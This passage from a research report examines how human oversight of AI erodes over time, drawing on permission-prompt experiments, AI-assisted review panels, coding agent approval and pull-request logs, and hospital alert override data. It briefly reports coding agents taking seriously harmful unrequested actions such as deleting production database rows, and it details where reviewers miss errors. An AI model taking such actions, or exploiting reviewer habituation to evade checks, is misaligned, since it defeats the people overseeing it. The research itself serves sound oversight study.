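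Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the study in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default, and a low score for human review supported that change. This interest doesn't invalidate the count of 143 out of 1,053, but it makes the missing details more important. The most useful would be the share of safe commands that the testers refused. In ordinary use, people reject only about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, their 5% catch rate late in a session was barely better than refusing at random.

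People did far better in an experiment with a different kind of agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant as it took 18 actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participants had been given. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

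In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown (40%), so they caught about 60%. They refused only about 6% of the necessary actions, so they were not simply refusing everything. Many of the 96 approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. They approved 32% of the other overreaching actions.

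Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught 60% and Anthropic's testers 14%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, whereas the testers had to read commands. More than a third of Yan's actions were overreach, so participants saw bad ones often. The session lasted about 11 minutes. Errors were also less clear-cut, because some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant had no instructions to buy. Some of the 96 approvals were therefore probably deliberate.

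Yan's other two groups saw fewer prompts. In one, a model approved eight routine actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant. In the other, participants wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were overreach | Overreach prompts approved |
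|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 39% | 40% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 70% | 46% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |

The second group had the fewest prompts, and 70% of them deserved a refusal, yet it did no better than the group that saw everything. This suggests that reviewers' main problem was not too many prompts or too few errors. The group with standing rules did worst, and not only because people who disliked an action could rule it out in advance and never see a prompt for it. Even counting every overreaching action, including those that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% went ahead in that group. Recruitment for the rules group continued after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not clean. Still, an organization that cuts the number of prompts should not assume that people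 will examine the remaining ones more closely.

### How a wrong answer changes the reviewer's own

A reviewer answering a permission prompt decides whether an action may go ahead. Reviewing a diagnosis or a drafted letter adds a difficulty, because the AI's answer can displace the one the reviewer would have reached alone.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project led by Sampura Research that collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI. Some asked whether a model had been deceptive, and others asked whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was true. A panel of three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the panel's. Other panels saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, shown in random order with a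 short rationale for each.

Panels that saw Sonnet's candidates were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided panels. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the assisted panels did better on the questions Sonnet got right. Per 1,000 questions, they gained about 48 correct answers on those questions and lost about 56 on the ones Sonnet got wrong. In a second method, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. This raised overall accuracy by two points, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

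Both methods removed around two-fifths of the corrections that people were there to make, but an organization that judged the assistance by overall accuracy would have considered the first method harmless and the second a modest success. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was correct, people who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking.

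Shi and colleagues present these results as comparisons between conditions, not as proof of cause. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment. They also scored the panels against answers that each model gave on its own, which could differ from the suggestions people saw. The drops of 16 points in one case and 14 in the other are too large to ignore, but they don't measure erosion, because people caught less as soon as they had help.

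In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the physicians missed two-thirds of these erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Omissions are hard to catch in a fluent draft because the reader has to think of the missing warning herself.

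A common proposal is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from a simulated AI. A randomly chosen half saw each recommendation before answering. The others answered first and could change their answer after seeing it.

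All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of errors they caught. Guessing between the two answers would have produced 50%. In that block, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%, while those who first formed their own view scored 52%. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings per block, the gap is too uncertain to show that forming a view first does harm, but there was no sign that it helps.

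Tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline, even though the order of the blocks was fixed, because the second group's accuracy before seeing the AI's advice held steady across all four blocks. From the second block on, it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the advice, so they were changing more right answers to wrong ones than wrong to right. Their confidence in their unaided answers also fell, though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

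Few physicians noticed that the AI had become less reliable, even though it went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 recordings. Only six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% over a year would be much harder for a busy clinician to notice.

Committing first at least records the reviewer's unaided answer, which an organization needs to measure reliance. Shi and colleagues list it among the remedies worth testing, along with showing reviewers the evidence an AI found but not its verdict. The heart-sound result is a reason to test committing first before adopting it, at least where reviewers have been told that the system is better than they are.

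### From hours in a laboratory to months at work

The longest exposure to AI suggestions in these experiments was about one working day. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) had 18 clinicians mark up medical notes for roughly eight hours each. They had to find every medical term in a note and match it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. In some notes, the software had already marked and labeled some of the terms.

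The clinicians corrected the software's wrong labels, but they were slightly less willing to remove incorrect markings and added fewer of the terms the software had overlooked. In exit surveys, they said they had been thorough. A log of their corrections would have given the same impression, because it would have included the labels they fixed but not the terms they never looked for. Clinicians' prior skill at the task also made no difference, so picking the most skilled reviewers might not prevent this kind of lapse.

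Repetition can also improve review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects, such as a payment program that handled refunds wrongly, and the quality of their oversight rose between the first round and the second. They began some additional evaluation in over 90% of cases even in the first round, so they had not become more willing to check. Their difficulty was choosing what to check. They examined risks connected to the task's requirements in 40 of 71 attempts. Of those 40, they produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, recognized it in 30 and fixed it in 26. A reviewer who learns where an agent tends to fail could keep improving for months, particularly if someone tells her what she missed. That knowledge would work against fatigue and complacency, but an hour-long experiment gives little idea of which effect would be stronger.

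Laboratory tests can also underestimate how many errors reviewers miss in their normal work. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment that slipped test cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, at one or two a week over nine months, so that cancer stayed nearly as rare as usual. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When a group of radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, with cancers common, they missed 12%. The experiment compared two settings and lasted nine months to keep cancers rare, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists missed more in the ninth month than in the first.

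The experiments support some conclusions about the workplace without extrapolation. If people miss most dangerous commands in their first few minutes, a company has a problem on the day it installs the tool. Other kinds of erosion take too long to observe in a laboratory. People don't lose the ability to write code in an afternoon, and participants in an 11-minute session don't live with the consequences of what they approve.

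The short-term decline is also hard to project over the hundreds of sessions in a year. Anthropic's testers went from catching 17% to catching 5% within a session, but Anthropic tested each of them only once. They might have been back at 17% the next morning, as Mackworth's telephone call would suggest, or they might have started a little lower each day.

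## What the logs of AI coding tools show over time

AI coding tools have logged millions of decisions that people made in their own work over months and years. The logs contain many acceptance rates but very few catch rates, meaning the share of faulty suggestions that reviewers caught.

### Code completion

GitHub Copilot, released to the public in 2022, began as a code-completion tool. It shows a suggestion in gray text at the cursor, and the developer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, analyzed telemetry from 934,533 Copilot users. These users accepted about 30% of suggestions in the first three months and a larger share after that, and the rise had not slowed after six months.

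Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, and his coauthors interpreted the rise in acceptance as growing productivity, based on an earlier survey in which developers who accepted more suggestions also reported getting more done. A footnote to that survey mentions ongoing research into possible overreliance. The survey can't rule out overreliance, because a developer who stops reading suggestions before accepting them will also accept more and feel faster.

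The least active fifth of developers accepted 31.9% of suggestions, compared with 26.2% for the most active fifth. Dohmke and colleagues took this as a sign that less experienced developers benefit more, but experienced developers may have noticed more faults in the suggestions. The analysis also included everyone who received suggestions during the period. If people who disliked Copilot stopped using it, they would have lowered the early average but not the later one, and the acceptance rate could have risen without any individual accepting more suggestions.

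Accepting a completion also commits a developer to less than approving a command does. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) notes that developers often accept a snippet and put off checking it until later. A high acceptance rate can therefore occur alongside careful review, as long as developers come back to the code.

A tool can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Users of the cloud completion service from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, accept about 30% of the suggestions they see, close to Copilot's 27.5% in 2022. If a filter hid half of the suggestions they would have rejected, they would accept the same code, but the rate would rise to 46%, because they would be accepting 30 suggestions out of 65 instead of 30 out of 100.

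Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, built such a filter from 66,329 logged suggestions at a large technology company. One of its most useful predictors was the share of recent suggestions that the developer had accepted. This may reflect habit, or some developers may do work that the tool is good at. Accepted suggestions also tended to come from older versions of the code editor. The company confirmed that newer editor versions generally came with newer models, so newer models were not associated with higher acceptance there. However, developers who put off updating may differ from the rest.

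*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 800 JetBrains users from October 2022 to October 2024. Half used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024 onward, and the other half never used it. The study measured users' general editing, not their acceptance of AI suggestions. The AI users' monthly typing grew by an average of 587 characters each month, compared with 75 for the others, and their monthly deletions grew by 102, compared with 7.6. For every 100 extra characters typed, the AI users made about 17 extra deletions and the others about 10.

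One would expect this if developers accept code and then repair it, but the telemetry doesn't identify which deleted text came from the AI. In a survey of 62 developers who used AI, half said they edited their code about as often as before. Developers may not accurately report changes in their own habits, though the survey and the telemetry covered different people.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

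A developer can ignore a completion by continuing to type, but with an agent in manual mode, the easy response is to approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which removes all permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

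Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press account, reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Most turns may need no correction, so this figure alone doesn't show poor oversight. The rise in interruptions with experience is also evidence against simple neglect, because people who had stopped watching would interrupt less.

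How much supervision the interruptions provide depends on why users interrupt. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 19% when users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. If these shares hold for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns, compared with 1.6% for new users.

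A turn can also contain one action or a hundred. Suppose new users' turns average 10 actions and experienced users' turns average 25. New users would then interrupt once per 200 actions and experienced users less often, once per 278. The median turn still lasted around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Interruptions per action in sessions with full auto-approval would be a better test of Anthropic's interpretation.

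An interruption usually comes after the action that prompted it. That matters little for an edit the developer can undo, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the developer can stop it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible among agents that customers build on its models. Watching and stepping in may work as well as approving each step, or better, for everyday mistakes. Full auto-approval does remove the user's only chance to refuse the rare irreversible command, although Anthropic's tester experiment suggests that most people would have approved it anyway.

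The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Many people in the low-experience group will never use the agent that heavily, and heavy users may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also suggests that some users may only have been slow to change Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

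Calibrated trust is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's figures on its own staff. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a Claude model judged whether each task had succeeded, so a fault that neither the user nor the model noticed would count as a success.

### Permission prompts and plans

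In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. If the two figures count the same thing, the rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. The models, the users and the commands that trigger a prompt may all have changed in between, so the drop is only weak evidence that users became less attentive.

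Claude Code users treat plans very differently from permission prompts. When the agent describes how it intends to carry out a task and asks for approval, they reject 39% of its plans, so as a group they are willing to disagree with it. Developers read a plan in plain language while they are thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts their work and shows them a command.

Plans also give people more to disagree with than commands do. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, but few commands leave room for such preferences. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so we can't conclude from the 97% that people have stopped reading.

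Anthropic had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and grade how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. The rates in ordinary sessions are presumably far lower, and the users who chose each mode may have been doing different work. But manual approval clearly let some serious errors through.

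Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's commands without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Focusing on the code is reasonable for ordinary bugs, which are visible in the finished code, but not for commands that read a password file or delete data outside the project, which may leave no trace there.

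Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than developers who did not. They surveyed people only once, so the order of events is unclear. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and approve more quickly.

### Standing permissions as missing data

Developers who are tired of permission prompts in Claude Code can write a rule that allows a whole class of commands, click "don't ask again", or start the session in bypass mode, which skips all prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass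 mode.

Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic says 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything, but its post doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The two permissions are nearly equivalent, because a Python script can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. Either about 48% or about 24% of all users had therefore in effect approved every shell command in advance.

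The approval log leaves out the actions these rules cover, so it can hide a large change. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands in a developer's first month, 100 of them wrong. She catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 20 correct ones. A year later, the agent is no better and she is no less careful with the prompts she sees, but her rules now cover 60% of its commands. Those commands are wrong as often as the rest.

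| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the agent proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Commands she was asked about | 1,000 | 400 |
| Commands she approved | 930 | 372 |
| Acceptance rate in the log | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong commands she stopped, out of 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commands that ran, by approval or by rule | 930 | 972 |

Her acceptance rate hasn't changed, but her catch rate across all commands has fallen from 50% to 20%. To detect this drop, her employer would have to record how many of the agent's actions were shown to a person.

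The example is pessimistic in one respect, because people tend to write rules for commands they consider safe, which should contain fewer errors. But if a developer's rules cover only safe commands, her acceptance rate for the remaining ones should fall. Some users also stop seeing prompts because they approve everything, and the users who remain in the log should be more skeptical. Both effects lower the logged acceptance rate, so if it still rises, as Anthropic's two figures suggest, the increase in what users let through is probably larger than the log shows.

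Broad rules also let people pre-approve dangerous commands. Anthropic suspends such rules in auto mode because the commands most capable of causing damage would otherwise bypass its classifier. In manual mode, the rules let those same commands run without the user's review. Automated checks further reduce the number of user decisions in the log. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user at all, so an approval rate for that mode would describe a small and unusual set of actions.

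### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written pull requests

Pull requests leave a fuller record than permission prompts. A reviewer on GitHub can approve the proposed code, request changes or only comment, and can attach inline comments to particular lines. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Together, these people submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths by experience.

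The first two columns of figures in the table are theirs. The other two can be calculated from the first two, because every review in the data is an approval, a request for changes or only a comment.

| Tenth of the reviewer's experience | Approved | Requested changes | Only commented | Approvals as a share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 27.9% | 11.2% | 60.9% | 71% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 11.3% | 61.6% | 71% |
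| 3 | 30.0% | 8.0% | 62.0% | 79% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 7.9% | 64.0% | 78% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 6.2% | 60.5% | 84% |
| 6 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 57.4% | 84% |
| 7 | 32.6% | 7.3% | 60.1% | 82% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 6.6% | 59.2% | 84% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 6.9% | 54.5% | 85% |
| 10 (latest) | 42.4% | 5.6% | 52.0% | 88% |

Approvals rose by 14.5 points in two stages. From the first tenth to the fifth, approvals rose by 5.4 points and requests for changes fell by 5.0. From the fifth to the last, approvals rose by another 9.1 points, nearly all of which came from a fall in comment-only reviews.

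Reviewers may not have become any more lenient in the second stage. The percentages count reviews, and a single pull request can receive several. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one in three of her reviews is an approval, but if she comments only once before approving, it is one in two. Less back-and-forth would raise the approval rate even if reviewers approved the same pull requests. The first stage is better evidence of leniency, because reviewers who gave a verdict increasingly chose to approve, though better code would have the same effect.

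Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews and found that 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Yu and colleagues argue for habituation mainly from a decline in effort, reasoning that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely. Inline comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

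In the models of rational checking, however, justified trust also reduces inspection. The rise in approvals may also explain part of the fall in comments. If approvals carried no inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the shift toward approvals alone would lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, almost the whole drop. Some approvals do carry comments, so this calculation overstates the effect. Comparing comments within each type of review would show how much of the fall is separate from the shift toward approvals.

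Median latency, the time from the opening of a pull request to its review, rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of reviewers' histories to 13.5 hours in the second. Most of those hours are probably waiting time, so the rise doesn't rule out habituation, even though habituated reviewers might be expected to approve faster. A reviewer who leaves a pull request overnight and then approves it in five seconds can have the same latency as one who studies it carefully the next morning. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers built up a backlog, which would also leave them less time for each review.

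In January 2025, reviewers on the same projects approved agents' work in 30.7% of reviews and people's work in 37.8%. By June, the rate for human-written code had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, which reached 41.7% in July. A general rise in leniency can't explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions, but a change in who does which work could. If developers began to give agents the simple fixes and keep the difficult changes for themselves, the agents' approval rate would rise and the human rate would fall, even if reviewers were no less strict.

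The results by agent do not settle the matter either.

| Agent | Reviewers | First-half approval rate | Change in the second half | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 points | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 points | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 points | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 points | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's rise is clearly above zero. If repetition makes reviewers less attentive, it should do so with any agent, but the samples for Codex and Cursor are too small to show whether it did. Yu and colleagues also found that, among people who had reviewed more than one agent, average approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers changed. But the calculation uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and improvements in all three agents could also produce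 similar rises.

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each reviewer that included both the number of reviews completed and the date. The number of reviews predicted approval, while the date barely did. This is better explained by a change in the reviewers than by agents improving for everyone at once. But the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, and each person's review count rises with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate.

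Reviewers' experience can also improve the code they review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and classified 28% of people's review comments on agents' work as instructions to an AI agent, so many reviewers are directing an agent as well as judging its work. As they learn to give clearer instructions, they should get code that deserves approval more often, and this improvement would depend on each reviewer's experience rather than on calendar time.

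The study is good evidence that reviewers changed how they respond to agents' code, but it can't show that they missed more errors, because nobody graded the code. Habituation probably contributed, since it appears readily in experiments, but the data would look much the same if better agents, clearer instructions and easier tasks accounted for most of the rise.

No independent replication exists yet, but *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) re-analyzed data from the same 400 reviewers and found a similar rise, from 30.5% to 36.6% between the first and second halves of a person's reviews. The increase was gradual, and the comments showed no steady decline on four common measures of informativeness. Yu and Liu had also worked on the first study, so the similar result supports the original calculation more than the finding itself.

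### AI code that nobody reviewed

Counting approvals leaves out pull requests that were merged (made part of the project) without any review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the full history of 2,860 GitHub projects that used coding agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. The median time before an agent's pull request was merged rose from around 20 minutes to two or three hours.

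Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the opposite of habituation, but the two studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues counted how much of the agents' work got any review, while Yu and colleagues looked at what reviewers decided. A project could start reviewing everything but do so less carefully than before. Wider review could also cause part of the rise in approvals, if the pull requests that projects used to merge without review were mostly simple. The study periods barely overlap, since most of the change that Agarwal and colleagues saw came after Yu and colleagues' data ended.

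Projects seem to have skipped review selectively. In those that merged some agent work without review, 69% of the agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganized code and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes ranged only from 8% to 14%. This looks more like a judgment about risk than fatigue, although a bad test can hide a bad change elsewhere.

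Estimates of how much AI code goes unreviewed depend heavily on which projects researchers include. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. Of those that were reviewed, 59% were reviewed only by other AI agents, so people took part in reviewing only 16% of the total. But in projects with both agent and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human-written ones. The 16% figure is low mostly because of projects with no human-written pull requests to compare.

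Later counts also differ. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests from agents in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, but 230 pull requests spread over at least six agents are too few to rank them. Amplifying counted only people whom GitHub lists as reviewers, while Agarwal and colleagues also counted a developer who discussed her own agent's pull request. That difference may explain much of the gap between Amplifying's 44% and Agarwal and colleagues' 12%.

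Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers at companies that use the vendor's analytics platform. Faros reports that "31% more PRs are merging without any review" and that median review time has increased fivefold. As worded, the 31% is a rise in the number of unreviewed pull requests. Their share could have fallen, because Faros also reports a 210% rise in tasks involving code. The 54% rise in bugs per developer is concerning, but weaker review is only one possible cause.

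Other evidence suggests that reviewers work harder on AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. The extra rounds also lower the share of reviews that are approvals, which is another reason to count pull requests instead of reviews.

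The measured rate of independent review can depend on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, that developer was the only person to review 40.1% of the agent's pull requests, and at least one other person took part in reviewing 25.4%. For human-written pull requests, someone other than the author took part in 48.0%. If the agent is considered the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of the agent's pull requests received independent review, a higher share than for human-written ones. That share falls to 25.4% if the agent is considered the developer's tool, because she was then reviewing her own work. She is well placed to see whether the agent did what she asked, but she is less likely than a colleague to notice that she asked for the wrong thing.

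## What clinical alert and AI records show over time

Since the 1990s, hospitals have logged how clinicians respond to automated warnings, so their records cover a much longer period than those of any coding tool. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules. Records of clinicians working with AI are newer, and few cover more than several months.

### What an alert log contains

Topaz, Seger and colleagues, in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, describe drug allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software compared it with the allergies in the patient's record and, if it found a match, interrupted with a warning before the order went through. A match was definite if the record listed the same drug, probable if it listed another drug from the same group, and possible if it listed a drug from a different group but people allergic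 to one group sometimes react to the other. The warning named the drug, the allergen, the type of match and any known reaction. The doctor then either canceled the order or overrode the alert and typed a reason.

The log records the alert, the decision and the reason. It doesn't show whether the doctor read the warning, and the recorded reason is weak evidence that she did. At the Boston hospital with data on reasons, 31% fell into the category "other", which included single letters such as "a" or "D". At a large hospital in Alabama, doctors choose a reason from a menu. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that physicians there often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common reason in that hospital's log, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions".

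A rule-based alert checks a decision the doctor has already made, whereas a doctor reviewing an AI's draft is checking the AI. Inattentive doctors tend to dismiss alerts but accept AI suggestions, so the rates measured for one don't apply to the other. Doctors can also learn which alerts to skip, because a fixed rule fires for the same visible reason every time. They can't learn a model's weak spots as reliably if the vendor keeps replacing the model.

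Clinicians who review alerts are in much the same situation as people who review a coding agent's work. Both get a long stream of messages, few of which change anything, and the quickest response lets them continue working. Researchers who study alerts based on fixed rules also have an advantage over those who study coding agents, because the alert system hardly changes. The Boston hospitals, for example, made only small additions to their rules in ten years.

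### Two decades of allergy alerts

Topaz and colleagues analyzed 611,192 allergy alerts from 2004 to 2013. Clinicians overrode 83.3% of alerts at the start of the period and 87.6% at the end, so the share they heeded fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

Earlier studies at one of the two hospitals found that override rates for allergy alerts were about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002. If the figures are comparable, most of the rise came in those first seven years, and the decade with the best data covers only the end of it. But the studies used different methods, which matters for changes of this size. Topaz and colleagues included only the most common alerts, which had a ten-year override rate of 86.3%, compared with 83.9% for all alerts. That 2.4-point difference is more than half as large as the rise over the ten years.

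A change in prescribing is one possible cause of the rise. Opioids triggered about a third of the allergy alerts in the late 1990s, 39% in 2002 and 48% in the 2004–2013 data. Clinicians overrode 88.7% of opioid alerts and about 84% of the others, so a nine-point increase in the opioid share would raise the overall rate by only about 0.4 points. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) also reports a rising rate among opioid alerts alone, which reached 89.7% in 2013.

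Repetition may explain more. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of alerts on first appearance and 89.7% of repeats, and about 72% of all alerts were repeats. Overriding an alert left the allergy in the patient's record, so the warning could return with a later order. Several hospital doctors said they didn't know their patients well enough to delete an allergy and thought the primary care physician should do it. If nobody corrects the record, false entries can build up over the years and increase the share of useless alerts. Clinicians could then override more alerts each year without changing how they judge them.

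Override rates also rose in a second series. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs' record system, where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 72 of 105 (69%) in 2001 to 341 of 420 (81%) in 2006. Because there were so few alerts in the 2001 data, the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percentage points.

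| Setting | Year | Override rate for allergy alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One Boston hospital | 1995 | about 50% |
| The same hospital | 2002 | about 80% |
| Two Boston hospitals | 2004 | 83.3% |
| The same two hospitals | 2013 | 87.6% |
| Veterans Affairs | 2001 | 68.6% |
| Veterans Affairs | 2006 | 81.2% |
| Alabama hospital | 2023 | 98.9% |

The Alabama figure comes from 101,492 alerts in a single year, so it can't be read as a continuation of the Boston trend. In Boston, clinicians overrode 74.6% of definite matches and 89.1% of probable ones, so the content of the warning still affected their decisions. In Alabama, the two rates were nearly equal, at 98.7% and 99.0%. Clinicians there accepted 120 of 9,806 warnings that the patient's record listed the exact drug being ordered. Masud and colleagues consider it possible that their doctors override most interruptive alerts automatically.

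Writers on alert fatigue often quote a much wider range, saying that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues take it from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. The range describes differences among studies of different hospitals and kinds of alert, so it doesn't measure change over time.

### A rise that began after a year

Pop-ups are an obvious possible cause of the high rates, and a hospital in Seoul did not use them. Its record system, launched in 2016, displays each drug warning as a line of text under the order while the doctor is still typing, and the doctor can ignore it and continue. Because doctors did not have to respond to the warnings, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, had to infer overrides from the orders themselves. They counted an alert as overridden if the doctor left the drug and the dose unchanged.

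Over 18 months, 993 doctors received 2.7 million of these alerts and overrode 61.9%, which is low for this field. The trend turned upward at month 12, and doctors' override rates averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. For the middle half of the doctors, the increase ranged from 1.5 to 9.3 points. It was larger among trainees and fellows than among professors, and larger among doctors who received more alerts.

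Cha and colleagues included only doctors who had written orders in every month, so staff turnover can't explain the rise. They suggest that a year of use may have caused enough fatigue to increase overrides. If so, a hospital that evaluated such a system for only six months would have concluded that responses were stable.

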